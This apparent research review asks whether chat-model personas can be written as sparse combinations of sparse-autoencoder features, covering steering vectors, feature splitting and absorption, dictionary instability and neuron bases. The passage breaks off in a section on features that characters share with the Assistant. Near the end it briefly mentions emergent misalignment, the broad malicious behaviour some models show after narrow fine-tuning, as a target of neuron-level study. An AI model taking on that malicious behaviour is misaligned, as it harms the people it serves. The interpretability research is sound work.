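# Can complex personas be expressed as sparse combinations of dictionary features?

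## What it means to express a persona with a few features

A chat model normally answers as a helpful assistant, but on request it will answer as a pirate, a tired schoolteacher or a villain. A persona is a consistent character like these, with its own traits, manner of speech, values and knowledge. As the model generates text, its internal state is a long list of numbers that changes with every word. Researchers can break that list into simpler parts called features, usually with a small extra network called a sparse autoencoder (SAE). An SAE has many features, but only a few are active at once. Some match things a person could name, such as legal language or apostrophes. The question is whether a whole persona amounts to a short list of features, and whether switching on those features would make the model play the character.

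### Activations and directions

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it has one vector per token, called an activation. Most work on personas looks at activations in the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) defines the residual stream as the sum of the original token embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. Every layer reads from this sum through a linear map and adds its own output back in. A vector that an experimenter adds at a middle layer therefore stays available to later layers unless one of them removes it. The coordinate axes of the residual stream have no special status, because rotating the whole space, along with every matrix that touches it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. Researchers therefore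 look for meaning in directions rather than in individual coordinates.

The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that concepts are directions. In the version in *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), each feature has its own direction, and several features together produce the weighted sum of their directions. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) notes that the field has no agreed statement of the hypothesis. Some researchers take it to mean only that each concept lies along a single direction. Others also require linearity, meaning that two concepts together give the sum of their vectors and doubling a concept's strength doubles its vector.

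A persona may not be a weighted sum of its traits, even if each trait has a clean direction. For example, sarcasm and warmth might each have one, while the representation of a sarcastic but warm character differs from any weighted sum of the two.

### More concepts than dimensions

A space of *d* dimensions has room for only *d* mutually perpendicular directions, and a residual stream has hundreds to tens of thousands of dimensions. A model that can continue almost any text presumably needs more concepts than that. Under the superposition hypothesis, the model stores more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap slightly. This overlap causes interference, because one active feature also looks like faint activity in its neighbours. Interference does little harm when features are sparse, meaning that each is rarely active. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks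 to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were always active, the networks stored only the two most important, but when the features were sparse, they began to store extra ones at overlapping angles.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a case small enough to check by hand. Two on-off features share a single number line, one stored as +1 and the other as −1, and each is active with probability *p*. A decoder that reads positive numbers as one feature and negative numbers as the other fails only when both are active, because they cancel to zero. At *p* = 0.05 it recovers about 95% of the variance of each feature, while the best linear decoder recovers only 50% however rare the features are. The next case puts three features in a plane at 120 degrees to each other. Recovery is perfect as long as only one is active at a time.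 If all three are equally active, they sum to zero, and no decoder can distinguish that state from one in which no feature is active.

That failure is a concern for sparse personas because a rich character has several traits at once, kept up for pages. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) gives the general rule for *k* features active together out of *m*. If any decoding method is allowed, a width of order $k\log(m/k)$ is enough. If a linear readout must recover every feature, the width has to grow nearly as $k^2$, so doubling the number of simultaneous features roughly quadruples the width they need. Adding a bias and a simple nonlinearity to the readout does not help much, and the encoder of a standard SAE is a readout of that sort. These results don't prove that personas have too many active features to read, but they do mean that the sparsity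 of personas has to be measured rather than assumed from the theory.

### The sparse autoencoder

Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, set out the standard design. An encoder turns an activation $x$ into a much longer list of feature strengths:

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big)$$

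ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so a strength is either zero or positive. A decoder then rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum:

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i$$

The vectors $d_i$, the columns of the decoder matrix, are the feature directions, and training holds each of them at length one. Training adjusts both halves of the network to minimise

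$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f(x) \rVert_1$$

The left-hand term penalizes poor reconstruction. The right-hand term, a constant $\lambda$ times the sum of the strengths, pushes the network toward using few features.

The dictionary is the full set of directions, and its size is the number of features. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features, all trained on the same layer of 512 neurons. L0 is the average number of features active on a token, so a dictionary can have a hundred thousand features and an L0 of fifty. "A few features" refers to L0, or to the number of nonzero weights in some sum. The count also depends on the dictionary's size, since a larger dictionary often replaces a broad feature with several narrower ones (feature splitting).

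People want to minimize L0, but it is not differentiable, so the loss penalizes the sum of feature strengths instead. This penalty also pushes the strengths below their true values. For an SAE with a single feature, a true strength of 1 and $\lambda = 1$, the loss is lowest at a strength of one half. Rajamanoharan and colleagues call this shrinkage, and their gated design largely removes it by separating the decision about which features are active from the estimate of how strong they are. In older SAEs, though, the strengths are systematically too low, so anyone who uses one to decompose a persona should expect the strengths to be wrong even where the features are right.

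The reconstruction error $\varepsilon(x) = x - \hat{x}$ is the part of the activation that the weighted sum leaves out. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) warns that an SAE's features need not be exhaustive. A standard check, loss recovered, replaces the activation with its reconstruction in the running model and measures how much worse the model's predictions get. Because this check averages over a whole evaluation dataset, an SAE can do well on it and still miss much of what sets villains and schoolteachers apart if they are rare in the data.

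### Steering, traits and personas

Steering means changing a model's behaviour by altering its activations while it runs. The simplest way is to add a fixed steering vector $v$ at one layer, $x' = x + \alpha v$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. The usual recipe for $v$ is the difference in means:

$$v = \bar{x}_{+} - \bar{x}_{-}$$

Here $\bar{x}_{+}$ is the average activation over text that shows the behaviour, and $\bar{x}_{-}$ is the average over text that does not. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) filters generated answers before averaging over their tokens, because answers in which the model fails to show the behaviour would only add noise.

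A cruelty vector depends on the choice of $\bar{x}_{-}$. Subtracting the average of kind answers from the average of cruel ones gives a vector that contains both more cruelty and less kindness, whereas subtracting the average of the model's ordinary answers gives the step from its default behavior to cruelty. Both are called cruelty vectors, but they may break down into quite different features.

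An SAE can also be used to steer, by raising the strength of one feature and decoding. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, raise it by a multiple of the largest feature strength in the current activation, then pass the decoder's output to the rest of the model. This loses whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, keep the error term, which reduces the edit to adding a multiple of $d_i$ to the original activation. Steering with a few features in this way is steering with a vector that has to be a short sum of dictionary directions.

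Steering usually targets a trait, a single behavioural tendency such as sarcasm or warmth that many characters can share. The terminology can obscure this because "persona" is also used for single traits. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* defines a persona as "a behavioral disposition", which is a trait as defined here. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) extracts a separate "persona vector" for each of 53 traits. Success with such vectors is evidence about individual traits, but it leaves open whether those traits can be combined into a character.

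Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, study something closer to whole characters. They listed 275 roles, from editor and jester to hive, and gave a model five system prompts for each role and 240 questions designed to bring out character. A second model judged whether each answer was in role, and the researchers averaged the activations over the answers that passed to get a role vector. They separately ran the same procedure on 240 traits. A role vector still captures less than a full persona, because it averages over answers to questions about character and does not show, for example, whether the schoolteacher knows any chemistry.

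### Three claims under one sentence

"This persona is a sparse combination of features" can mean three things, and it helps to give them names.

Sparse activity means that, while the model speaks as the persona, its activation at each token is close to a weighted sum of a few features. Those features may differ from one token to the next.

Sparse direction is the claim that the vector $v$ that, on average, separates the persona from the default is close to $\sum_i w_i d_i$, with only a few nonzero weights $w_i$, which may be negative.

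Sparse control is the causal claim that setting a few features by hand, with no instruction in the prompt, is enough to make the model speak as the persona.

The three claims are logically separate, although they sound like weaker and stronger versions of one finding. An experiment can support one without testing the next.

### Why sparse activity does not give a sparse direction

Split every activation into its SAE parts, $x = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i + \varepsilon(x)$. Average over the persona's tokens, average over the default's tokens and subtract. The bias cancels and leaves

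$$v = \sum_i \big(\bar{f}_i^{\,\text{persona}} - \bar{f}_i^{\,\text{default}}\big)\,d_i + \big(\bar{\varepsilon}^{\,\text{persona}} - \bar{\varepsilon}^{\,\text{default}}\big)$$

Every feature whose average strength differs between the two conditions gets a nonzero weight in $v$. Suppose a pirate persona has 1,000 features that are never active in the default, each active on 5% of tokens. A typical token then has 50 of these features active, which is fairly sparse, but the average over tokens has all 1,000. However, features for grammar and topic that are equally strong in both conditions drop out of the subtraction, so $v$ may need fewer features than any single activation does. We can't tell from the algebra which of these happens for real personas.

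The formula also allows negative weights, which an SAE cannot produce. Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024), in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, studied a vector for corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction. Of the features active on their contrasting prompts, 51.2% were stronger on the prompts without the behaviour. These features should have negative weights in $v$, but an SAE encoder can only return zero for them. Feeding $v$ to the encoder also goes wrong because a difference of averages is much shorter than a real activation and lacks the components that all activations share, so the encoder's bias dominates the result.

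*Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) treats the direction as a separate problem, which suggests that sparse feature activity isn't enough to show that the direction itself is sparse. It trains a separate SAE on steering vectors, with a small dictionary and no decoder bias, so each reconstructed vector is purely a sum of learned directions.

Lu and colleagues found that 4 to 19 principal components, depending on the model, account for 70% of the variance among their role vectors. This makes the set of roles fairly low-dimensional, but it doesn't show that each role is a sparse combination of dictionary features. A principal component is whatever direction best captures the spread of the data, and it may itself be a blend of thousands of features. Conversely, sparse personas can form a high-dimensional set. If a hundred personas each used three features and shared none of them, their vectors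 could span 100 dimensions, the maximum for a hundred vectors.

### A worked example

Now grant that a persona direction is nearly sparse. Let it be

$$v = 3d_1 + 2d_2 + 1d_3 + r$$

where the three features are perpendicular to one another and have length one, and $r$ is a remainder, perpendicular to all of them, with squared length 2. Since everything is perpendicular, squared lengths simply add up: 9 + 4 + 1 + 2 = 16.

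| Kept | Squared length | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| $d_1$ | 9 | 56% |
| $d_1, d_2$ | 13 | 81% |
| $d_1, d_2, d_3$ | 14 | 88% |
| $d_1, d_2, d_3$ and $r$ | 16 | 100% |

Most people would call this a success for sparsity. The sum of the three features also points in almost the same direction as $v$, with a cosine similarity of 0.94.

The table doesn't show how the rest of the model responds. For a small push, the effect on some measure of the persona is the size of the push in each direction times the model's sensitivity in that direction, summed over directions. If the sensitivity is 0.1 along each of the three features and 2 along $r$, the features contribute 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.6, and the remainder, whose length is about 1.4, contributes 2.8. The three features account for 88% of the squared length but less than a fifth of the effect. By this estimate, scaling them up nearly sixfold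 would produce the full effect, but the push would then be more than five times as long as the original vector. Steering at such strengths tends to reduce coherence, the fluency and relevance of the text.

If the sensitivity along $r$ were zero, the same three features would produce the full effect. The shares in the table are identical in both cases, so we can't use them to distinguish the two.

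In real dictionaries, feature directions overlap. Mayne and colleagues report a pair of features with a cosine similarity of −0.82. The sum of one unit of each has a squared length of 0.36, compared with 2 if the features were perpendicular. Two features with large weights can therefore nearly cancel, so the share explained by each feature no longer has a clear meaning.

### Why a sparse direction does not give sparse control

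Guo and colleagues prove a general version of this example, that observations of a model on ordinary text do not in general determine the effect of an intervention. Ordinary text shows how the output varies along the paths that activations take, but a steering edit usually pushes activations off those paths, and observations don't show how the output changes there. The model's gradients provide that information. Guo and colleagues tested this by switching off single features in four pairs of model and SAE. Gradients predicted the direction of the change in 91–97% of cases, compared with 17–35% for a linear fit to observed activity. The tasks were short completions, such as naming the language people speak in Turkey, so the percentages may not carry over to personas, but the argument does, because a difference in means is also a summary of observed activity.

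Arad and colleagues describe the same gap among features. Some features respond to patterns in the input, others push the output towards certain words, and few do both strongly. One feature was active on the word "primary". Amplifying it strongly made the model repeat "school", as though "primary" had just appeared in the text. A feature that is reliably active while the model plays a schoolteacher could likewise detect classroom vocabulary but have little influence on what the model writes next.

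Shi and colleagues grade claims about a feature on six levels, from its presence in the activations to an account that correctly predicts new interventions. They stress that meeting one level does not necessarily imply meeting another. A good reconstruction of $v$ ranks low on this scale. A claim of sparse control must reach at least the fifth level, where intervening on the feature changes behaviour through the claimed pathway.

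Personas are harder to express this way than most single traits because much of a character's behavior depends on the situation. The tired schoolteacher is short with colleagues, patient with a struggling pupil and precise about chemistry. A fixed set of feature strengths applies the same push at every token, so the rest of the model has to supply this variation. A model trained on many stories about schoolteachers may need only a small push to do so, and once it has written a few sentences in character, they act as a prompt for the next ones.

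A few features might be enough to control a persona even if the persona's direction can't be expressed as a sparse combination of features. The full difference between the persona and the default might involve thousands of features, but a handful could trigger the persona while most of the rest are consequences of playing the part.

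## How dictionary size and choice change the number of features needed

Sparse activity, sparse direction and sparse control all involve counting features, and the count depends on the dictionary. Training a larger SAE on the same layer, or retraining the same SAE from a different random initialization, usually produces a different list of features for the same persona, often of a different length.

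### Feature splitting

A small dictionary might have a single feature for mathematics, while a larger one has separate features for algebra and geometry. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) reports a simple case of this splitting in Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. One SAE with about 16,000 features had separate features for tokens that start with lowercase l and uppercase L, instead of one for both.

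To detect splits, they trained a linear classifier to recognise a starting letter from the single most useful feature, then from the best two, and so on. They counted a split whenever one more feature raised F1 by more than 0.03. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both false alarms and misses.) Adding a second feature helped a lot for the letter L but hardly at all for N. Splits were more common in SAEs with a lower L0.

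Splitting can raise the feature count of a persona although nothing about the model has changed. If a general sarcasm feature gives way to one for sarcasm about work and another for sarcasm about politics, a character who is sarcastic about everything needs both. (GPT-4o has several separate sarcasm features.) We can estimate the cost. Let $p$ be the direction of sarcasm in general, and let each narrow feature point along $p + c_i$, where $c_i$ is its topic and all these directions are perpendicular and of length one. Adding up several narrow features makes the topics matter less, because each topic appears once and $p$ appears every time. With $n$ narrow features, the best possible cosine similarity to $p$ is

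$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + 1/n}}$$

The match is 0.71 with one feature, 0.82 with two and 0.95 with ten. For a close match, a trait that took one feature in the small dictionary takes about ten in the larger one.

### Feature absorption

Chanin and colleagues also describe a subtler problem, which they call feature absorption, that can arise when one feature implies another. The word "short" starts with S, so whenever a feature for "short" is active, a feature for "starts with S" should be active too. But the SAE can add the starts-with-S direction to the "short" feature and leave the general feature inactive on that word. This gives an equally good reconstruction with a lower sparsity penalty. If the two directions are perpendicular and each has strength 1, the penalty for two separate features is 1 + 1 = 2. A single feature of length one that points along their sum needs a strength of only $\sqrt{2}$,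 so its penalty is about 1.41.

The researchers showed the effect in a toy setting with four known features in 50 dimensions. When the features were independent, an SAE recovered all four. When the data was changed so that the second feature appeared only alongside the first, the SAE's latent for the first feature stayed inactive whenever the second was present, and the direction of its latent for the second became a mixture of both.

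In Gemma 2 2B, one feature identified words starting with S fairly well (F1 of 0.81) but was inactive on "short", where a feature for variants of that word was active instead. The "short" feature had only about a fifth of the main feature's cosine similarity with the starts-with-S direction, but its activation was about five times as strong, so it contributed a similar amount. Switching off the "short" feature had a far larger effect on the model's ability to name the first letter than switching off any other feature. With the starts-with-S part removed from its direction, switching it off no longer had a significant effect.

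Absorption occurred in every language-model SAE tested, including hundreds of public ones, and was more frequent in larger and sparser dictionaries. The measure is conservative because it counts only cases where the general feature is completely inactive and one other feature clearly replaces it.

For personas, absorption can raise or lower the number of features needed. Pirates nearly always use archaic speech, so a pirate feature could absorb the archaic-speech direction. The list of active features for a pirate would then be shorter, but it would wrongly suggest that the pirate speaks modern English. Describing archaic speech across many characters would take more features, because its activity would be split among features for pirates, knights and prophets.

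The distortion is probably worse for sparse activity than for sparse direction. In the toy setting, the general feature kept the correct direction but failed to activate on some inputs where it should have. Someone who fits a persona vector with freely chosen weights could still use that direction, even though the encoder rarely activates the feature.

A feature in one dictionary can also correspond to several in another. Leask (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, trained a second SAE on the feature directions of the first. Features from a large dictionary were often combinations of features from a smaller one. Chanin and colleagues recount an example from earlier work of this kind, in which an "Einstein" feature broke down into "German", "physicist" and "starts with E". The Einstein feature therefore adds either one or three to a persona's feature count,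 depending on whether the analyst breaks it down.

### Different runs find different features

Even two dictionaries of the same size can contain different features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of SAEs on the same data in the same order, varying only the random starting weights. They matched the features one to one and counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder vectors each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of its match. The share of features that met this threshold was 42% for SAEs with about 32,000 features on the small model Pythia 160M, and only 30% for SAEs with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B.

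As more SAEs are compared, the share of features found in only one of them falls slowly. Among nine SAEs trained on Pythia, about 35% of the features in any one appeared in none of the other eight. SAEs overlapped less when they had larger dictionaries or more features active at once, and more when they were trained longer.

These large disagreements may matter less than the percentages suggest. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features and 64 active per token. They compared only decoder directions, which makes a match easier to find. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. Roughly half the features were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of runs, and roughly a tenth were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%.

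Removing the stable features harmed the reconstruction and the model's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. Unstable features were active less than half as often as stable ones and tended to respond to spelling, such as words that start with "Tro". Stable features more often had descriptions like "words related to peace and calmness". A trait such as warmth looks more like a stable feature, but these experiments did not test for persona features, and GPT-2 is a small, old model.

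Dictionary size had no consistent effect on stability. The share of stable features in three of the settings that Gerasimov and colleagues tested was:

| Model and layer | 16,384 features | 32,768 features | 65,536 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 4 | 34% | 36% | 39% |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 18 | 68% | 63% | 51% |
| Pythia 160M, layer 7 | 51% | 57% | 32% |

Their explanation for much of the instability is geometric. Suppose that many of the model's true features lie in one plane. One SAE may choose one pair of axes for that plane and a second SAE may choose another. None of the axes match, yet both SAEs describe the same plane. The researchers built artificial data with 80 features in general directions and 20 squeezed into a plane. The 80 reappeared in nearly every run, while the 20 reappeared in only about a quarter of them. In GPT-2, the unstable features of one run likewise spanned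 nearly the same subspace as those of another. (A concept that traces out a curved surface in activation space could produce the same kind of ambiguity.)

If part of a persona lies in such a subspace, its direction may be fully reproducible even though its list of features is not. A vector that lies along one axis of the first dictionary counts as one feature, but it may fall halfway between two axes of the second and count as two.

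A feature with a convincing label, such as "weary teacher", may be absent when the SAE is trained again. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on an untrained GPT-2 with random weights, they found almost no stable features, but automatically generated descriptions of the features could still score well.

### The case for atomic features

In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (October 2026), Peng, Kleinberg and Garg argue against the view that every dictionary divides up the activations differently, which would mean that there might be no correct number of features for a persona. They assume that each representation is exactly a sum of at most $K$ features, called atoms, from one fixed and possibly enormous list. If the atoms occur in enough combinations and strengths, the list is unique in a strong sense. No other dictionary can describe every representation exactly with fewer than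 $K$ features at a time, and any dictionary with fewer features in total must sometimes use at least $2K$ at a time.

Actual SAEs are presumably too small to contain all the atoms. The central result, the recovery principle, is that an SAE of limited size still finds the commonest ones, provided its L0 is suitable. Let $p_i$ be the probability that atom $i$ is active on a text, and let $T(m)$ be the sum of these probabilities over all atoms beyond the $m$ commonest. A dictionary of size $m$ is sure to recover atom $i$ if

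$$p_i \ge C\,T(m)$$

for some constant $C$. As the dictionary grows, $T(m)$ shrinks and rarer atoms meet the condition.

Peng and colleagues derived three predictions and tested them on SAEs of nine sizes, doubling from 512 to 131,072 features. The SAEs were trained on 90 million texts embedded with gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b.

| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| Many features of a small dictionary have matches in every larger one. | Of the features in dictionaries of 4,096, 73% (Gemini) and 69% (Nemotron) had a match in each of the five larger sizes. |
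| Dictionaries trained on different data share the features that are common in both. | Between 26% and 59% of features matched, compared with at most 15% for principal components. |
| Large enough dictionaries contain both broad features and their narrower versions. | For word prefixes, places and species, average recovery at every level was best at 65,536 or 131,072 features. |

The third prediction is the most surprising because it implies that broad features lost to splitting should return. Peng and colleagues explain this with three atoms, one each for pets, dogs and cats. If the dictionary has room for only one feature, it learns mostly "pet", with a little dog and cat mixed in. With room for two, the best choice is "pet plus dog" and "pet plus cat", so no feature is active for all pets. With room for three, it can have a feature for each atom, including the general pet feature again.

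This pattern appeared for words starting with "a". In the Gemini dictionary of 512 features, one feature caught 96% of the words that start with "ab". The closest thing to a general "a" feature caught only 24% of them at 2,048 features, but 95% at 131,072. The dip disappeared when the smaller dictionaries could use as many active features per text as the largest. This suggests that splitting comes mainly from allowing too few active features per text (a low L0), and less from dictionary size itself.

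That partly conflicts with Chanin and colleagues, who concluded that changing an SAE's size or sparsity was unlikely to fix absorption, though they agreed that very sparse SAEs have more of it. But their Gemma dictionaries had only about 16,000 or 65,000 features, and they studied the residual streams of models that write text. Peng and colleagues used embedding models, which only turn a whole text into one vector. An embedding has to represent what a text contains, but a persona also has to influence what the model writes next. Peng and colleagues call residual streams a natural next test.

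If the theory holds there too, the number of atoms in a persona would be a property of the model, and a large enough dictionary with the right L0 could reveal it. The theory would also predict which personas are hard to describe. Sarcasm is common in ordinary text, so even a modest dictionary should have a feature for it. Describing the habits of one unusual character might require a very large dictionary, or training data that includes more of that character.

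### What a dictionary leaves out

A persona can have a short list of features because the dictionary lacks the rest. To convey how much SAEs miss, Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting one of the best SAEs of the time into a model's residual stream usually made its predictions as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth or a hundredth of the compute. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, broadly agreed in a reply but warned that converting the damage into compute is difficult. Another reply noted that loss recovered, the standard check, often compares the SAE against a baseline in which the activation is replaced with zeros. This baseline performs so badly that almost any SAE looks good by comparison.

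The reconstruction error contains more than random noise. In the artificial data of Gerasimov and colleagues, the SAE often replaced a true feature with a somewhat different one, and the error contained the difference. Adding the error back to the substitute and grouping the results partly recovered the true features. A persona's trait can therefore be partly in the list of features and partly in the error. This kind of dictionary may also be unable to capture some of the error, because Engels and co-authors, cited by Chanin and colleagues, found that not all SAE error breaks down linearly.

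Leask measured what small dictionaries miss by moving features into them from larger ones. Some of these features could replace existing ones that behaved similarly. Others improved the reconstruction when added, so they captured information the smaller dictionary lacked.

The concepts an SAE misses can be very specific. One of Paulo and Belrose's SAEs had a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and the feature's description predicted its activity well. Its partner in a second SAE responded to unrelated word fragments. Someone who used only the second SAE to study a Supreme Court clerk persona might never learn that the first feature was possible.

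An SAE can fail to learn a concept even if the concept is common. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, trained SAEs on GPT-2's activations for unfinished sentences in which one of two people gives something to the other. If a sentence introduces Mary and John and then has John handing over a book, the model should name Mary as the recipient. To do this, it represents several attributes at once, including both names and their order. When two attributes appeared in the same activation, the SAEs tended to learn only the one with the larger magnitude, even if the difference was slight. Makelov and colleagues call this feature occlusion. If it also happens with personality traits, an SAE could learn a character's sarcasm but miss a warmth that has a smaller magnitude and affects the character's behavior just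 as much.

### Why a bare count is not meaningful

The simplest way to make personas sparse is to add each one to the dictionary as its own feature. A pirate persona, for example, then takes exactly one feature. Lu and colleagues' 275 role vectors would make such a dictionary for 275 roles. But this sparsity wouldn't be evidence about how the model builds its personas, because any set of vectors, even random ones, can be made sparse in the same way.

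A milder version of this can happen by accident. Makelov and colleagues measured how many features they had to change to edit a piece of information inside the model, such as a name. They needed to change fewer with SAEs trained on sentences like the one about Mary and John than with SAEs trained on general web text. The model and task were the same, so the difference came from the dictionary. An SAE trained on role-play transcripts might likewise describe pirates with fewer features than one trained on web pages. A fair test of sparsity would fix the dictionary before testing it on personas absent from its training data.

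The number of features needed also depends on how the dictionary encodes information. Makelov and colleagues stress that features may allow precise edits even if they don't correspond to the attributes people would choose. Suppose a model has to distinguish 28 names. The obvious dictionary has one feature per name, but eight features are enough if each name activates a different pair, because eight features form 28 pairs. Mary might be features 1 and 2, and John features 1 and 3. Feature 1 then no longer stands for a particular name, and each name takes two features instead of one. Identifying a name takes $\log_2 28 \approx 4.8$ bits in both cases.

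Bits are a better basis for comparing dictionaries of different sizes. Naming $k$ features out of $N$ takes

$$\log_2 \binom{N}{k}$$

bits. For 10 features, this is about 188 bits if there are 2.1 million to choose from and about 118 bits if there are 16,384. For 188 bits, we could name about 17 features from the smaller dictionary. "Ten features" from the larger one is therefore a much longer description than it sounds. The strengths need bits too. If each strength takes four more, ten features from the larger dictionary cost about as much as 15 from the smaller.

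This sum leaves out the information needed to specify the dictionary itself, which is where the complexity lies when every persona has its own entry. Naming one of 275 roles takes only 8.1 bits, but someone has to supply 275 vectors, and each new role needs another. Choosing three traits from a dictionary of 20 takes slightly more, 10.2 bits, but the 20 vectors cover 1,140 characters, most of which nobody had to think of in advance.

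Peng and colleagues' work also suggests when a trait dictionary is correct and when the choice is arbitrary, because their uniqueness proof requires the strengths of the atoms to vary freely. If a model's pirates always combined menace and archaic speech in the same proportion, we could not tell from its activations whether "pirate" is one feature or the sum of two. If the model can also play a harmless pirate with very archaic speech and a menacing one with almost none, two trait entries can describe both pirates, but a single pirate entry can't. Researchers can measure how freely a model's traits vary.

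### Neurons as a ready-made dictionary

Training a dictionary requires choosing its size, sparsity and data, and the result also depends on the random seed. The neurons in each layer of a model already form a dictionary that requires none of these choices. They are the hidden units of the layer's MLP, a block that processes each token separately. Each neuron adds a fixed vector, scaled by its activation, to the residual stream, so the vectors are the dictionary's directions and the activations are the feature strengths.

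Interpretability researchers mostly gave up on neurons because many of them seemed to respond to unrelated things. One neuron in an image model, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Superposition was the leading explanation, and SAEs were the proposed remedy. In 2026 several groups returned to neurons. In January, Arora, Wu and colleagues reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of features as SAEs. In October, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, as a working hypothesis, that the field had misread the classic evidence for superposition.

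In November, his colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire followed with experiments on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many groups of neurons (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*). Setting the weakest 92.2% of the activations in those groups to zero raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Most neurons had one main role. Given a short description of a neuron, a second model could distinguish passages that activated it from random text with 95% accuracy.

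In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, an Anthropic Fellows Program post from later that month, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined both what activates neurons and what they add to the output. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. They also found that facts are usually spread over many neurons, although those neurons generally represent related concepts. If characters work like facts, their neurons would be easy to interpret but too numerous for a short list.

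*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) questions the claim that neurons are sparse. It applied the same limit of a 2.9% rise in loss to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons that a model had to keep fell from 37.9% to 21.5% as the models grew, but the number needed per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000 because the larger models have many more neurons. These totals cover all layers, so they aren't comparable with the L0 of a single SAE. A closer comparison is between the Qwen model, where Tigges and colleagues kept 320 neurons per layer for each token and also left one always-active group untouched, and the GPT-2 SAEs of Gerasimov and colleagues, which used 64 features.

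Using neurons as the dictionary would make a persona's feature count reproducible, since two teams studying the same model would start from the same features. It would also remove one problem with decomposing steering vectors, because neurons can have negative activations, while an SAE encoder returns zero in place of negative values. But attention and the original token embedding also contribute to the residual stream, so part of a persona vector may not come from neurons.

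The counts for sparse activity would probably be higher with neurons than with an SAE. The count for sparse direction is harder to guess because it depends on how many neurons have a different average activation under the persona than under the default, which the figures above don't measure.

There is some encouraging evidence for sparse control. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, selected neurons by what activates them and what they add to the output. Steering with those neurons' vectors worked about as well as trained methods. Shone and Dunlap also compared fine-tuned models with their original versions, neuron by neuron, to find the neurons behind trained behaviours. These included emergent misalignment, the broad malicious behaviour that can appear after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples. Emergent misalignment is closer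 to a whole character than most single traits are, but these results don't show how many neurons a persona such as a tired schoolteacher would need.

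## What activations show when a model plays different personas

A persona's feature count depends on the dictionary, so comparisons between personas are easiest to interpret when the model and dictionary stay the same. Researchers can compare personas by counting the features active for each one, or by averaging each persona's activations and measuring how many dimensions the averages spread across. These methods measure different things, so a single character can have more than a thousand active features even though fewer than twenty dimensions capture most of the differences among hundreds of characters.

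### Features that characters share with the Assistant

*Many Are My Names* (Danilov, Nourbakhsh et al., 2026) compared three situations in Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model with 34 layers. In the first, the model answered as its default Assistant. In the second, a one-line system prompt made it Jamy, a janitor at a CD store; Jane, an English teacher; an assembly robot; or Poppy, a dog. In the third, it wrote stories with characters in them. The prompts involved 25 emotions, which the researchers expected to bring out differences between speakers. They collected 42,500 samples, each containing 50 generated tokens.

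They used an SAE with about 65,000 features at each of three layers. They looked only at tokens where information about the speaker seemed likely to collect: the five tokens between the user's turn and the model's, the word "you" in the user's message and the word "I" in the reply. Even at these few positions, 11,755 different features were active at layer 9, 31,357 at layer 17 and 26,364 at layer 22, which is between 18% and 48% of the dictionary. To get from there to a usable list, they applied four filters:

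1. A feature had to be active in at least 40% of samples, or 60% for the pronouns.
2. It could not be about equally common for all the speakers and the stories.
3. It had to stay active when the researchers reworded the prompt, for example from "You are" to "Respond as". (They did not apply this filter to the pronouns.)
4. Steering with it had to change at least 10 of 12 generated texts in at least two of six test groups.

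Fewer than 1% of the features passed. Danilov and colleagues then counted a feature as present for a speaker if its average strength for that speaker was at least half its highest average for any speaker.

| | Layer 9 | Layer 17 | Layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features that passed the filters | 108 | 225 | 196 |
| Share of these present for any one speaker | 53–58% | 35–46% | 26–35% |
| Present for all four characters | 34 | 30 | 12 |
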